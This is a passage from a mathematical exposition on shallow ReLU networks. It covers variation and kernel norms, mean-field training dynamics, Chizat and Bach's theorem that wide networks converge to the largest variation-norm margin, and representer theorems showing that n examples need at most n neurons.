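The variation norm takes the least total mass because different measures can represent the same function. Suppose u₁, u₂ and u₃ are unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, the six neurons σ(u_k·x) and −σ(−u_k·x) add up to (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)·x, which is zero. Their total mass is 6, but the variation norm of the zero function is 0.

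The norm also depends on the inputs for which the representation must hold. On the whole line, f(x) = x has a variation norm of 2, attained by σ(x) − σ(−x). On positive inputs alone, σ(x) is enough, and the norm is 1. When a network fits data, only its values at the training inputs are constrained, and minimizing the norm also selects its values between them.

### What a small norm says about the number of neurons

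A function f with a small variation norm can need infinitely many neurons for an exact representation, but a moderate number can approximate it. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks*, attribute the argument for this to Maurey. If a measure with total mass M represents f, we can draw m neurons at random, with probabilities proportional to the absolute weight the measure gives them, and give each an output weight of M/m with the sign it has in the measure. The resulting network equals f on average. If no single neuron has a root-mean-square output above δ, the typical error is at most Mδ/√m, so at least one draw has an error no larger than that.

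With M = 2 and δ = 1, 400 neurons reduce the error to 0.1, regardless of the number of inputs. DeVore and colleagues also cite a sharper result, that the error falls like m to the power −(½ + 3/(2d)) for d inputs. For three inputs the error is proportional to 1/m, but for many inputs the rate is only slightly better than 1/√m.

These bounds show that a good small network exists, but they don't show that training will find one. The bound for an error of 0.1 is 400 neurons, which is still a lot of features. The bound of n neurons for fitting n examples exactly comes from a different argument.

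### One normalization

From here on, the variation norm uses neurons with ‖u‖ = 1. If the neurons have biases, u includes the bias as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1, unless the biases are explicitly free. With this choice, the minimum variation norm among networks that fit the data equals the minimum of ½‖θ‖² over the same networks.

Chizat and Bach instead put a neuron's input and output weights together on one unit sphere, so that ‖w‖² + v² = 1. The product |v|·‖w‖ is then at most ½, so representing a function takes twice the total mass. Their variation norm is therefore twice the one used here and corresponds to ‖θ‖² itself, and margins per unit of norm are half as large. For the better solution to the two-point problem, the margin divided by the variation norm is 0.515 in the convention used here and 0.258 in theirs. The value 0.258 is the normalized margin from the last section.

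Bach's convention also differs when inputs have length up to R. He appends R instead of 1 and uses weight vectors of length 1/R, which keeps the neurons' outputs bounded. The two conventions agree when R = 1.

### The kernel norm

A second way to measure functions starts from the same collection of neurons but prefers to spread the weight. Let τ be the uniform probability distribution on the unit sphere, and write

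f(x) = ∫ p(u) σ(u·x) dτ(u),

where p(u) is the density of output weight at direction u. The variation norm is the smallest possible value of ∫|p| dτ, or the limit of such values if the best measure has lumps. The kernel norm, or F2 norm, is the smallest possible value of (∫p² dτ)^½. By Jensen's inequality it is never smaller than the variation norm.

With m random directions u_j in place of the sphere, let neuron j have output weight p_j/m. If every p_j is 1, the network uses all the neurons equally and both norms are 1. If one p_j is m and the others are zero, the network uses a single neuron with output weight 1. Its variation norm is still 1, but its kernel norm is √m, which is 1,000 for a million neurons and tends to infinity as m grows.

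The name comes from the function

k(x, x′) = ∫ σ(u·x) σ(u·x′) dτ(u),

a kernel, which measures how similarly the random neurons respond to two inputs. For d-dimensional inputs at an angle φ to each other, Bach gives the formula

k(x, x′) = ‖x‖·‖x′‖·((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ) / (2πd).

Among functions that fit n examples, the one with the smallest kernel norm is a weighted sum of k(x, x₁), …, k(x, x_n). Finding the weights is a convex problem with n unknowns, whereas finding the best new neuron under the variation norm is NP-hard, including for ReLUs.

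The two norms lead to different solutions even with a single training example x₁ of length 1 and the requirement f(x₁) = 1. The single neuron σ(x₁·x) has the smallest possible variation norm, which is 1. The solution with the smallest kernel norm has density p(u) = 2d·σ(u·x₁), which gives positive weight to half of all neurons. Its kernel norm is √(2d), or about 14 when d = 100. At an input of length 1 orthogonal to x₁, the single neuron outputs 0, while the kernel solution outputs 1/π, about 0.32.

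### Why one neuron is expensive in high dimension

A single ReLU neuron has a variation norm of 1 in any dimension. Its kernel norm over the whole sphere is infinite, because its weight sits at one point and has no density. A function with a finite kernel norm can only approximate the neuron, by spreading the weight over many neurons with nearby directions.

How much this increases the kernel norm depends on how many directions are nearby. In three dimensions, about 0.76% of all directions lie within 10 degrees of a given one, and spreading a total weight of 1 evenly over them gives a kernel norm of about 11. In ten dimensions, the fraction is about 2 in 100 million, and the kernel norm is about 7,300. Random sampling has the same problem. Among 1,000 random directions in three dimensions, the closest to a given target is typically about 3 degrees away. In 100 dimensions, it is about 72 degrees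 away, which is too far to approximate the target.

An even spread may not be the best choice, but Bach's analysis shows that the best choice also needs a very large kernel norm to make the error small in high dimensions. If d counts the appended 1, the smallest average error achievable with kernel norm δ scales as δ^(−3/(d−1)). Reducing the error tenfold therefore multiplies the required norm by 10^((d−1)/3), which is 1,000 when d = 10 and 10³³ when d = 100.

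The gap is much smaller for a linear function. If f(x) = u·x with ‖u‖ = 1, the variation norm is 2 in every dimension, while the kernel norm is 2√d. Kinks are a bigger problem for the kernel norm, because it is infinite unless the function has at least about d/2 derivatives (Bach and Chizat, 2021, *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*).

The same difference appears in the learning bounds. Suppose the target is a Lipschitz function of a single unknown projection of 100 inputs. Ignoring logarithms and constants, Bach's bound on the excess error with the variation norm falls like n^(−1/4) for n examples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. For a general Lipschitz function of the inputs, the bound falls like n^(−1/103), and halving it takes 2¹⁰³ times as much. His bounds for the kernel norm do not improve when the target depends on only one projection. These are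 all upper bounds, so they do not prove that kernel methods must perform this badly.

According to Bach and Chizat, training only the output layer of a very wide network with random input weights leads to the classifier with the largest margin for the network's kernel norm. Training both layers of the same network leads instead to the classifier with the largest margin for the variation norm, under the conditions of Chizat and Bach's theorem.

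### One input: adding up changes of slope

For functions of one real variable, the variation norm has a concrete meaning. First suppose that the biases are free, so the penalty covers only the other weights, and an added constant costs nothing. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that the norm is then

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

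The integral is the total variation of the slope. It is also defined for functions with kinks, where each kink adds the size of its change in slope.

The formula arises because a kink at b can come from either a right-facing neuron, σ(x − b), or a left-facing one, σ(b − x). Each adds 1 to the slope as x passes b, and the two functions differ only by the straight line x − b. So f″ fixes the sum of the right-facing and left-facing output weights at each kink, and only their difference, q(b), can vary.

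The contribution at b is ½|f″ + q| + ½|f″ − q|, which equals the larger of |f″| and |q|. The only constraint on q is that its integral must equal the sum of the slopes of f at the two ends of the line. If this sum is no larger in absolute value than ∫|f″|, some q satisfies the constraint with |q| ≤ |f″| everywhere, and the minimum total is ∫|f″|. Otherwise |q| must exceed |f″| somewhere, and the minimum total is the absolute value of the sum.

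The function f(x) = x shows why the second term is necessary. Its slope never changes, so the integral is zero, but the slopes at the two ends add up to 2.

Penalizing the biases changes the price of a kink. A neuron with input weight w and a kink at b has bias −wb, so its input-weight vector has length |w|·√(1 + b²). A unit change of slope at b therefore costs √(1 + b²) instead of 1. Boursier and Flammarion proved that, if the network may add any straight line at no cost, the norm is exactly

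∫ √(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx.

If straight lines also count toward the norm, the norm has an additional term for the straight part. The examples below include this term. The last function is a rounded ramp that equals 0 up to x = 0, x²/2 from there to x = 1, and x − ½ after that.

| Function | Norm with free biases | Norm with penalized biases |
|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 1 | 1 |
| x | 2 | 2 |
| Tent T(x) | 4 | 7.26 |
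| The same tent moved 10 to the right | 4 | 46.2 |
| Rounded ramp | 1 | 1.15 |

The tent's slope changes by 1, −2 and 1, so its norm without penalized biases is the sum of their absolute values, 4. With penalized biases, its norm is √2 + 2√3.25 + √5 ≈ 7.26, which matches the earlier sum of its neurons' weights. Moving the tent leaves the norm without penalized biases unchanged but multiplies the norm with them by more than six. When the penalty includes biases, the norm therefore depends on where the origin is, and shifting all the data can change which fit has the smallest norm.

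The rounded ramp bends gradually, so it needs infinitely many neurons. Without a penalty on the biases, it has the same variation norm as the single neuron σ(x − ½), which has the same straight segments on either side of the bend. Penalizing the biases makes the single neuron's norm slightly smaller, at 1.12 against 1.15, and this difference matters for sparsity.

On a bounded interval, looser formulas replace the exact ones. For inputs between −1 and 1, *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) bounds the norm of a finite network using the sum of its absolute slope changes, together with the slopes and intercepts of its straight pieces.

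### Several inputs

With more than one input, adding up slope changes means collecting them along each hyperplane where a neuron could have its kink. The Radon transform does this by replacing a function with its integrals over all hyperplanes. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie et al., 2019) shows that, for d inputs and free biases, one can determine the norm by applying the (d + 1)/2-th power of the Laplacian to f, taking the Radon transform of the result, and integrating the absolute value. The Laplacian is the sum of the second derivatives in the coordinate directions.

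Roughly, one power of the Laplacian turns a neuron into a spike along its kink, and the Radon transform gathers that spike into a single point. The remaining (d − 1)/2 powers undo the blurring that the transform causes. With one input, the total power is 1, the Laplacian is f″, and the result is again the total change of slope.

Ongie and colleagues also showed that the norm is finite for every function with more than d + 1 integrable derivatives. This condition is demanding when d is large, but it is sufficient, not necessary. For example, a single neuron has norm 1 even though its first derivative is discontinuous.

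## Infinitely wide networks and the largest variation-norm margin

Finding the classifier with the largest margin for a given variation norm is a convex problem over all possible neurons, but gradient descent does not solve it directly. It adjusts the weights of a fixed set of neurons, and a narrow network can get stuck at a poor margin, as in the two-point example. Chizat and Bach proved that an infinitely wide network does not get stuck in this way, provided that training converges.

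### A network as a distribution over neurons

Take the network as an average instead of a sum:

f(x) = (1/m)·[v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + v_mσ(w_m·x)].

This only changes the units, because dividing every weight in the earlier formula by √m has the same effect. Each neuron is a point (w_j, v_j), and the network is a set of m such points. If the points start at random and m grows, their distribution approaches a probability distribution μ over neurons, and f(x) becomes the average of vσ(w·x) over μ. This is called the mean-field limit.

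A convex loss is convex in μ, as it is in the network of every possible neuron. Bach and Chizat point out that this convexity relies on the neurons sharing no weights, which is no longer true with a second hidden layer.

During training, a neuron's velocity depends only on its own position and on the network's current predictions, through which the other neurons affect it. The cloud therefore moves like a fluid, with one velocity at each position at any given time. This motion is a Wasserstein gradient flow, which is steepest descent when the distance between two clouds is the root-mean-square distance that the points must travel to turn one into the other. For differentiable activations, Chizat and Bach show that the motion of the cloud of m neurons approaches this flow as m grows, uniformly over any bounded interval of training time.

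### From the distribution to the sphere

Let r be the length of the vector (w, v) and η its direction. By homogeneity, the neuron contributes r² times as much as a neuron of length 1 in the same direction. The function depends only on the total r² in each direction, so we can replace μ by a measure ν on the unit sphere, where each neuron adds mass r²/m at η. The total mass of ν is ‖θ‖² in the earlier units. Dividing ν by its total mass gives a normalized measure ν̄, and the smallest score under ν̄ is the normalized margin.

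For the exponential loss, let p_i be exp(−q_i) divided by the sum of these terms over all examples, so that p_i is example i's share of the loss. Define

J(η) = Σ p_i y_i φ(η; x_i),

where φ(η; x) is the output of a neuron of length 1 in direction η. Chizat and Bach study the flow that raises log(1/ℒ). It follows the same path as the flow that lowers ℒ, at a different speed. With τ as time on this clock,

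dr/dτ = 2r·J(η), and dη/dτ is the gradient of J along the sphere.

Each neuron turns towards directions with larger J, and its mass r² grows at the relative rate 4J(η). Neither the turning nor the relative growth depends on r.

The two-point example, with inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼) both labelled +1, can be solved at infinite width. If the weights start as Gaussians, everything is symmetric between the two points, so p₁ = p₂ = ½ throughout and J never changes. Among the neurons with positive output weights:

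- about 84% start active on exactly one point and turn towards it, where J is 0.258;
- about 7.8% start active on both points and turn towards the vertical, where J is 0.125;
- about 7.8% start inactive on both and never move.

A neuron with a negative output weight shrinks until it switches off or its output weight becomes positive. The mass near the two points eventually grows like exp(1.03τ), while the mass near the vertical grows only like exp(0.5τ). The share of ‖θ‖² near the vertical therefore tends to zero, which leaves the solution with one direction per point and the largest possible margin.

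This takes extremely long in ordinary training time. The vertical group's share falls roughly like (log t)^(−0.51), so it drops by only about 30% between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000.

### The theorem

The largest-margin problem for the variation norm is

γ₁ = max over ν̄ of min over i of y_i ∫ φ(η; x_i) dν̄(η),

where ν̄ ranges over all probability measures on the sphere. (This uses Chizat and Bach's convention for the norm.) The theorem assumes the following:

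- The neurons are homogeneous of order 2, and every neuron has a counterpart that computes its negative.
- The loss has an exponential tail, like the logistic loss.
- The neuron's output on each training input is a differentiable function of its weights, with a Lipschitz gradient, and satisfies a mild technical condition. No combination of these functions across examples vanishes identically, so the network can fit any labels.
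- The initial distribution covers every direction, as a Gaussian does.
- The normalized measure ν̄ converges as training continues, and so do the loss-gradient weights p_i.

Under these assumptions, the limit of ν̄ attains γ₁.

According to a corollary, the normalized margin of finite networks tends to γ₁ as the width and the training time go to infinity, whichever limit is taken first. This is because the smoothed margin can hardly fall once the weights are large, so a network that has come close to γ₁ stays close. For any tolerance, some finite width is therefore enough, but the corollary gives no formula for it.

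### Why covering every direction is enough

By minimax duality, a measure ν̄ attains γ₁ exactly when there are weights p_i, summing to 1, such that all the mass of ν̄ lies on directions where J is largest and all the weight in p lies on examples with the smallest score. Chizat and Bach show that the limit of training satisfies both conditions.

Because the p_i converge, J converges to a fixed function J∞. Its maximum M is positive, because J∞ is not zero everywhere and every neuron has a negative counterpart. For a small ε > 0, let K be the set of directions where J∞ is at least M − ε. For almost every ε, the gradient of J∞ is non-zero on the boundary of K and points inwards, so late in training no neuron leaves K. The mass in K then grows at least as fast as exp(4(M − 2ε)τ).

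Late in training, no mass enters the region of directions where J∞ is below M − 4ε, and the mass already there grows at most like exp(4(M − 3ε)τ). Its share of the total therefore falls at least as fast as exp(−4ετ). Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the limit has all its mass where J∞ equals M, which is the first condition. The total mass and the score of every example also go to infinity, so the examples with the smallest normalized score dominate the loss, which gives the second condition.

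The proof uses full coverage only to ensure that K contains some mass at the start. The flow moves directions smoothly and reversibly, so it cannot empty a region in finite time. A finite network, however, may start with no neurons in K. At the stuck solution of Vardi and colleagues, J is 0.125 at the only working neuron and 0.258 in the directions of the two data points, where there is no neuron to grow. In the extreme case, a cloud that starts as a single point stays a single point, however many neurons it contains.

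Homogeneity of order 2 makes a neuron's relative growth rate depend only on its direction. If the order were 3, a neuron's length would grow at rate 3r²·J(η). A neuron with half the J of another but three times its length would then reach infinite length first if neither changed direction, so initial lengths could determine which neuron dominates.

The theorem identifies the problem that training solves, but not how many neurons the solution has. J∞ may reach its maximum at two isolated directions, as in the two-point example, or on a whole curve. Suppose the inputs fill the unit circle, all with label +1, and the neurons have no biases. Spreading the mass evenly over all input-weight directions is optimal and gives every input the same score. No finite set of directions does as well, because some input always scores below the average. A separate result shows that with finitely many examples,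 a solution with finitely many neurons always exists. Bach and Chizat say only that the optimum will "often" have finite support.

### The gaps in the theorem

Chizat and Bach leave open whether ν̄ and the p_i converge. Both always have limit points, so the convergence assumption is that each has only one. Ji and Telgarsky's proof of directional convergence doesn't settle the question, because it applies to networks with finitely many weights.

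The main theorem also excludes the ordinary ReLU, which is not differentiable at zero. It covers squared ReLU neurons, ±σ(w·x)², which are homogeneous of order 2 without a trainable output weight. For ordinary ReLU networks, Chizat and Bach prove a version in which the training set is a continuous distribution of inputs, with a gap between the two classes, and each neuron starts with ‖w‖ = |v|. This version also assumes that the gradient of J converges uniformly, which requires J∞ to be continuously differentiable. Chizat and Bach say this can fail if the limiting weights p sit on separate points, as they always do with a finite training set. So neither version covers a ReLU network trained on finitely many examples, the case of most interest here.

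The result also gives no convergence rate, in width or in training time. The standard bound on the error between a finite network and the mean-field limit grows exponentially with training time. If the bound grows like exp(t)/m, where m is the number of neurons, keeping it as small at t = 20 as at t = 0 takes about 500 million times as many neurons. Experiments suggest that far fewer are enough. Bach and Chizat trained networks with the square loss to reproduce a target network with four neurons and two inputs. With 100 or 1,000 neurons, all the neurons ended up in the target's directions. Training also reached the optimum with 20 neurons, which the theory does not explain, but could fail with five.

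Chizat and Bach prove a convergence rate for the case where the neurons' directions are fixed and only their lengths change. With step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, the best margin reached in the first t steps is within about (log t)/√t of the largest margin possible with those directions. For 1,000 neurons and a million steps, the main term of the bound is about 0.07 times the largest output of any single neuron. The result does not cover training that also moves the directions, which is what makes training both layers useful, since fixed directions can require exponentially many neurons in high dimension.

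### Work from 2025 and 2026

*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) relaxes the requirement of exact homogeneity in a related theorem, which says that if the distribution of neurons itself converges, its limit minimizes the loss. The new version covers two-layer networks with sigmoid, tanh, GELU or SiLU activations, as well as a single layer of softmax attention with infinitely many heads, under technical conditions that vary by case.

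Instead of homogeneity, the proof uses an escape region, a set of neuron positions from which output weights grow forever whenever the network stays near a non-optimal limit. If the initial distribution covers all positions, some neurons are always in that region, so the network cannot converge to that limit. For GELU, one argument relies on the function being close to a ReLU when the weights are large, and it needs inputs with a continuous density. Another argument allows finite data under a different condition.

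Petit and colleagues still assume that the distribution of neurons converges. On separable data the logistic loss has no minimizer, so their theorem implies only that this distribution cannot converge. It gives no information about the limiting direction or the margin.

For the square loss, *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence with a rate for infinitely wide ReLU networks. The proof assumes inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, an even target function, positive output weights and a starting point close enough to the target. The target is an infinitely wide network with some weight in every direction. With four-dimensional inputs and a starting density with two derivatives, the loss falls at least as fast as t^(−2.5). In simulations with 800 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, training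 also converged from starting points not covered by the theorem. Training here ends with every direction active because the target requires it, so the mean-field flow does not by itself produce few active neurons.

Two other papers study how wide a network must be to stay close to the mean-field limit. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) shows that, for targets that depend on a single projection of the input, a number of neurons polynomial in the input dimension is enough to follow the limit throughout training, even when training takes polynomially long. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) gives a more general condition for the square loss. If the square root of the mean-field loss has a finite integral over all time, and some regularity conditions hold,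 a wide enough finite network stays close to the limit throughout training, however long it runs. When the loss falls faster than 1/t², the numbers of neurons, training examples and steps needed to reach a loss of ε are polynomial in the input dimension and 1/ε.

The logistic loss on separable data falls slowly, roughly as 1/t, so the integral of its square root over time is infinite. Even a direct analogue of Glasgow and Bruna's theorem would therefore not apply to margin maximization.

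A modified algorithm has a proven convergence rate for problems of this type. The duality above describes a game in which one player chooses a distribution over neurons and the other chooses a distribution over examples. *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (2022) gives an algorithm for such games that moves a finite set of points and adjusts their weights. If it starts close enough to the solution, its error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that the solution is unique and has finitely many points, so the result cannot be used to show that the solution is sparse. The guarantee also disappears as the step size goes to zero, so it does not apply to gradient flow.

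### What the margin implies for new data

Chizat and Bach also bound the error of the largest-margin classifier on new data. Let Δ_r be the distance between the two classes after projecting the inputs onto the r-dimensional subspace that separates them best, and let R be the largest length of an input. Leaving out small correction terms, their bound for the variation norm is proportional to

(R/Δ_r)^((r+3)/2) / √n,

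with a constant that depends on r. For the kernel norm they prove the same bound only with r equal to the full input dimension d. Suppose that 15-dimensional data have two relevant coordinates. Halving the gap between the classes then multiplies the variation-norm bound by about 5.7 and the kernel bound by 512.

The bound can still be far too large to be useful. In Chizat and Bach's experiments with d = 15 and n = 256, R is at most about 1.94 and Δ₂ is at least 1/8. With these values, the expression above is about 59, so the bound is uninformative unless the constant is small. The bound also does not depend on the number of neurons, so a largest-margin solution spread over a thousand directions has the same guarantee as one with four.

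### Experiments with 1,000 neurons

Chizat and Bach tested the theory on ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. The first two input coordinates fell in small disks arranged in a square grid, and each disk had a random label. Any other coordinates were uniform noise. They trained all layers of some networks and only the output layer of others. Training only the output layer leads to the largest margin for the kernel norm.

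On four training sets with two inputs, full training gave decision boundaries made of straight segments with visible corners. Training only the output layer gave boundaries that looked like smooth curves. These boundaries are also made of straight pieces, as in every finite ReLU network, but their 1,000 random kinks are too small and numerous to see. The visible corners suggest that full training concentrated the weight on far fewer directions, although Chizat and Bach did not report a count.

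In higher dimension they used a three-by-three grid and averaged over 20 runs. They first varied the number of training examples with the input dimension fixed at 15, then varied the dimension with 256 training examples. Full training had lower test error in both comparisons. Its error still depended on the dimension, even though only two coordinates matter. This is consistent with the bound, because the noise coordinates increase the length of the input vectors and therefore R.

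### Large initial weights and the lazy regime

In another experiment, the initial weights were drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 40. With weights this large, a tiny relative change can alter the output a lot. If w = v = 40 and the input is 1, the neuron outputs 1,600. Raising both weights by 0.0125, or 0.03%, raises the output by 1.0002. The linear approximation gives an increase of 1, so it is almost exact.

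In this situation, called the lazy regime, training the network is close to training its linear approximation around the initial weights. The kernel of this linear model, the tangent kernel, measures how similarly the network's outputs on two inputs respond to small changes in all the weights. Unlike the kernel for output-layer training, it includes changes to the input weights.

A network can also become lazy because of its scaling. Petit and colleagues explain that an infinitely wide network stays close to its linear approximation under the standard tangent-kernel scaling. With the factor 1/m used here, neurons move appreciably even at infinite width.

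Chizat and Bach trained a two-input network with a small step size, and it went through both regimes in a single run. Its classifier first approached the largest-margin solution for the tangent kernel, then left it and converged to the largest-margin solution for the variation norm. Neurons hardly turn in the lazy regime, so if training stops there, the network still has nearly all the distinct directions it started with, even if it already classifies every training example correctly.

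## Why n examples need at most n neurons

An infinitely wide network can reach the largest margin for the variation norm while spreading its weight over infinitely many directions. With n training examples, some network with at most n neurons reaches the same margin with the same norm. This kind of result is called a representer theorem. We already know that n neurons can fit any labels, but that fact alone does not rule out needing huge weights and therefore a larger norm.

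### The proof for the largest margin

Among functions f with variation norm at most 1, we want one that maximizes the smallest score y_i f(x_i). Only the n scores matter, so we can treat each function as a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates are its scores.

1. A neuron with unit weight vector u and output weight 1 or −1 gives the point ±(y₁σ(u·x₁), …, y_nσ(u·x_n)). As u moves over the unit sphere, these points form a closed and bounded set A.
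2. If the output weights of a network have absolute values adding up to 1, its point is a weighted average of points in A. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of A, which we call K. It also contains the points of networks with a smaller total, because A contains the negative of each of its points. Infinitely wide networks reach nothing outside K, because the convex hull of a closed and bounded set in n dimensions is itself closed.
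3. Let γ be the largest margin and z* a point of K that attains it. This point lies on the boundary of K, since otherwise we could raise all its coordinates slightly and stay inside K. More precisely, K does not meet the region where every coordinate exceeds γ. Both sets are convex, so a hyperplane separates them. This means that there are weights p_i ≥ 0, adding up to 1, such that Σ p_i z_i ≤ γ for every z in K, with equality at z*.
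4. Write z* as an average of points in A. None of these points has a weighted sum above γ, and their average has exactly γ, so each of them has exactly γ. They therefore all lie in one hyperplane, which has dimension n − 1. Carathéodory's theorem states that an average of points in a k-dimensional space is also an average of at most k + 1 of them. With k = n − 1, at most n neurons are enough.

Bach uses a version of Carathéodory's theorem for cones, which gives the same bound for any objective that depends only on the n outputs.

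### Removing neurons one at a time

The cone version has a short proof that also shows what happens to the weights. Suppose a network has more than n neurons. Let α_j > 0 be the absolute value of neuron j's output weight, and let a_j be its point in A. More than n vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are numbers c_j, not all zero, with Σ c_j a_j = 0. If the c_j have a negative sum, we flip all their signs, so we can assume Σ c_j ≥ 0.

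We now replace each α_j by α_j − t·c_j and increase t from zero. The scores stay the same and the total weight does not grow. At some t a neuron's weight reaches zero, and we can delete that neuron. Repeating this leaves at most n neurons.

For example, take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1, and three neurons with output weight 1 and weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Both examples score 1.71, and the total weight is 3. We can take c = (1, 1, −√2). At t = 1, the first two neurons have output weight 0 and the third has output weight 2.41, and both examples still score 1.71.

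But at the new input (1, −1), the original network outputs 1 and the reduced network outputs 0. The theorem only concerns outputs on the training examples, so the reduced network may predict differently on other inputs.

For the margin problem, we can improve slightly on the bound of n neurons. Only the examples tied for the smallest score must keep their scores exactly, since the other scores can change a little without lowering the minimum. So we apply the procedure only to the tied examples, adding an example to the list whenever its score falls to the smallest. Each step either deletes a neuron or adds a tied example, so the process ends. The result is an optimal network with no more neurons than tied examples.

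### Regression and extreme points

In regression, the labels can be any numbers, and the aim is to minimize the training loss plus the variation norm. Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding Neural Networks with Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* that n neurons are again enough if the loss is convex and grows without bound as the predictions do.

The proof by Bartolucci and colleagues uses extreme points. A point of a convex set is extreme if it does not lie on a line segment between two other points of the set, like a corner of a square. Among the measures with total mass at most 1, the extreme points are the single neurons with output weight 1 or −1. A measure of mass 1 with weight in several directions is not extreme, because we can split it into two parts, rescale each to mass 1, and write the original as a weighted average of the two. Bartolucci and colleagues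 then apply a general theorem of Bredies and Carioni, by which such a problem has a solution built from at most n extreme points.

For ReLU neurons on the unit sphere, we can also argue directly. Given any solution, the measures that produce the same n training outputs with the least possible total mass, M, form a convex set that is compact in a suitable sense. By the Krein–Milman theorem, this set has an extreme point μ.

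Suppose μ had weight in more than n directions. We could then cut the sphere into n + 1 regions, each containing some of the weight, and split μ into the corresponding parts. Each part produces a list of n training outputs. These n + 1 lists are linearly dependent, so some nonzero combination of the parts outputs zero on every training input. Adding or subtracting a small multiple of this combination does not change μ's training outputs, and the two operations change its total mass by equal and opposite amounts. Since M is the minimum, both changes must be zero. But then μ is the midpoint of two other measures in the set, so it cannot be extreme.

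So every extreme solution has at most n neurons, although a mixture of several extreme solutions can have more.

### The dual function

The weights p_i in step 3 contain more information than the proof needs. They define a function on the unit sphere,

g(u) = Σ p_i y_i σ(u·x_i),

which is the weighted average score of a single neuron with weight vector u and output weight 1. For any non-negative weights p_i adding up to 1, and any f with variation norm at most 1,

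min y_i f(x_i) ≤ Σ p_i y_i f(x_i) ≤ max |g(u)|.

The first inequality holds because an average is at least as large as the minimum, and the second because f is a mixture of neurons. Every choice of p therefore gives an upper bound on the margin. The dual problem is to choose p to minimize this bound, and with the weights from step 3 the bound equals γ.

With these weights, both inequalities are equalities for every optimal f. These equalities give the two optimality conditions from the analysis of infinitely wide networks, where J was g with the output weight included as a variable. The first is that every neuron in an optimal network lies where |g| is largest and has an output weight with the same sign as g. The second is that every example with p_i > 0 scores exactly γ. The p_i are also the multipliers λ_i of a globally optimal KKT point, rescaled to sum to 1.

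Bach interprets the maximum of |g| as the Hausdorff distance between two zonotopes, one defined by the positive examples and the other by the negative examples. Each zonotope is the set of all sums Σ b_i p_i x_i over its examples, where p_i is the weight of input x_i and every b_i is between 0 and 1. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point in either zonotope to the nearest point of the other. Solving the dual problem therefore means choosing the weights that bring the two zonotopes as close together as possible.

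### XOR: four examples, four neurons

In an example with four inputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have label +1, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) have label −1. The inputs are the corners of a square, and opposite corners share a label. This is the XOR pattern, which no linear classifier can reproduce. The neurons have no biases.

By symmetry, p_i = ¼ is a natural guess. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = |z|,

g(u) = (|u₁| − |u₂|)/4.

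On the unit circle |g| is at most ¼, so no network of variation norm 1 has a margin above ¼. It reaches ¼ at only four points: (±1, 0), where g is positive, and (0, ±1), where g is negative. If we put a neuron at each of these points, with output weights ¼, ¼, −¼ and −¼, the network computes

f(x) = (|x₁| − |x₂|)/4.

All four examples score ¼, which matches the upper limit, so γ = ¼ and the guess for p was right. (In the convention of Chizat and Bach, the margin is ⅛.)

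The zonotopes give the same value. The positive examples give the horizontal segment from (−¼, 0) to (¼, 0), and the negative examples give the vertical segment from (0, −¼) to (0, ¼). Each endpoint of either segment is ¼ away from the other segment.

No other measure on the circle is optimal. An optimal network can only use the four directions where |g| = ¼, and each of those neurons is active on only one training example. Each example therefore needs an output weight of at least ¼ in absolute value from its own neuron. The absolute values total only 1, so each must equal ¼. Every optimal network uses exactly four directions, each pointing at one training example, so the bound of n cannot be lowered in general.

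Without biases, a network with three neurons cannot even classify these points. A neuron that is active on (1, 0) is inactive on (−1, 0), so the positive examples need two neurons with positive output weights, and the negative examples need two with negative output weights.

Biases change this. With a 1 appended to every input, the network

0.4σ(x₁) + 0.4σ(−x₁) − 0.2

has three neurons, counting the constant as a neuron with zero input weights and a bias of 1. It has a total weight of 1 and a margin of 0.2. The largest margin is still ¼, because |g| with the same p is still at most ¼ and reaches it only where the bias is zero. The optimal network is therefore the same one with four neurons, and here the largest margin requires more neurons than classification does.

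### How loose the bound can be

In other cases the optimum has far fewer than n neurons. Suppose 100 inputs of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, with 50 labelled +1 and 50 labelled −1. The optimal network has two neurons, one pointing along the sum of the positive inputs with output weight ½ and the other along the sum of the negative inputs with output weight −½. Every example scores 1/(2√50), or about 0.071. With p_i = 1/100, the maximum of |g| has the same value and occurs only at these two directions, so every optimal network uses exactly these two directions.

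A network with one neuron pointing at each example has a margin of only 0.01 for the same total weight. Sharing neurons between examples gives a larger margin here because a single neuron can be active on all 50 inputs of a class. In the XOR example, the two inputs of each class point in opposite directions, so no neuron can be active on both.

The number n is therefore an upper bound, and it can be large. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the bound is 60,000 neurons, which is small only compared with an infinitely wide network.

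### Existence without a procedure

The theorem shows that a sparse solution exists but gives no procedure for finding one. The method of removing neurons produces a sparse optimal network only if the starting network is already optimal.

In kernel methods, the data determine which n functions make up the solution, but for the variation norm, as Bach points out, we do not know in advance which n neurons to use. The two neurons in the example with 100 inputs do not point at any training example. Bartolucci and colleagues note that their theorem, unlike its kernel counterpart, has no immediate computational consequences.

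The conditional gradient method that Bach describes adds one neuron at a time, like the method of Bengio and colleagues, but it scales down the existing output weights instead of refitting them. For a smooth loss and a fixed limit on the variation norm, the loss after t steps exceeds its minimum by at most a constant divided by t.

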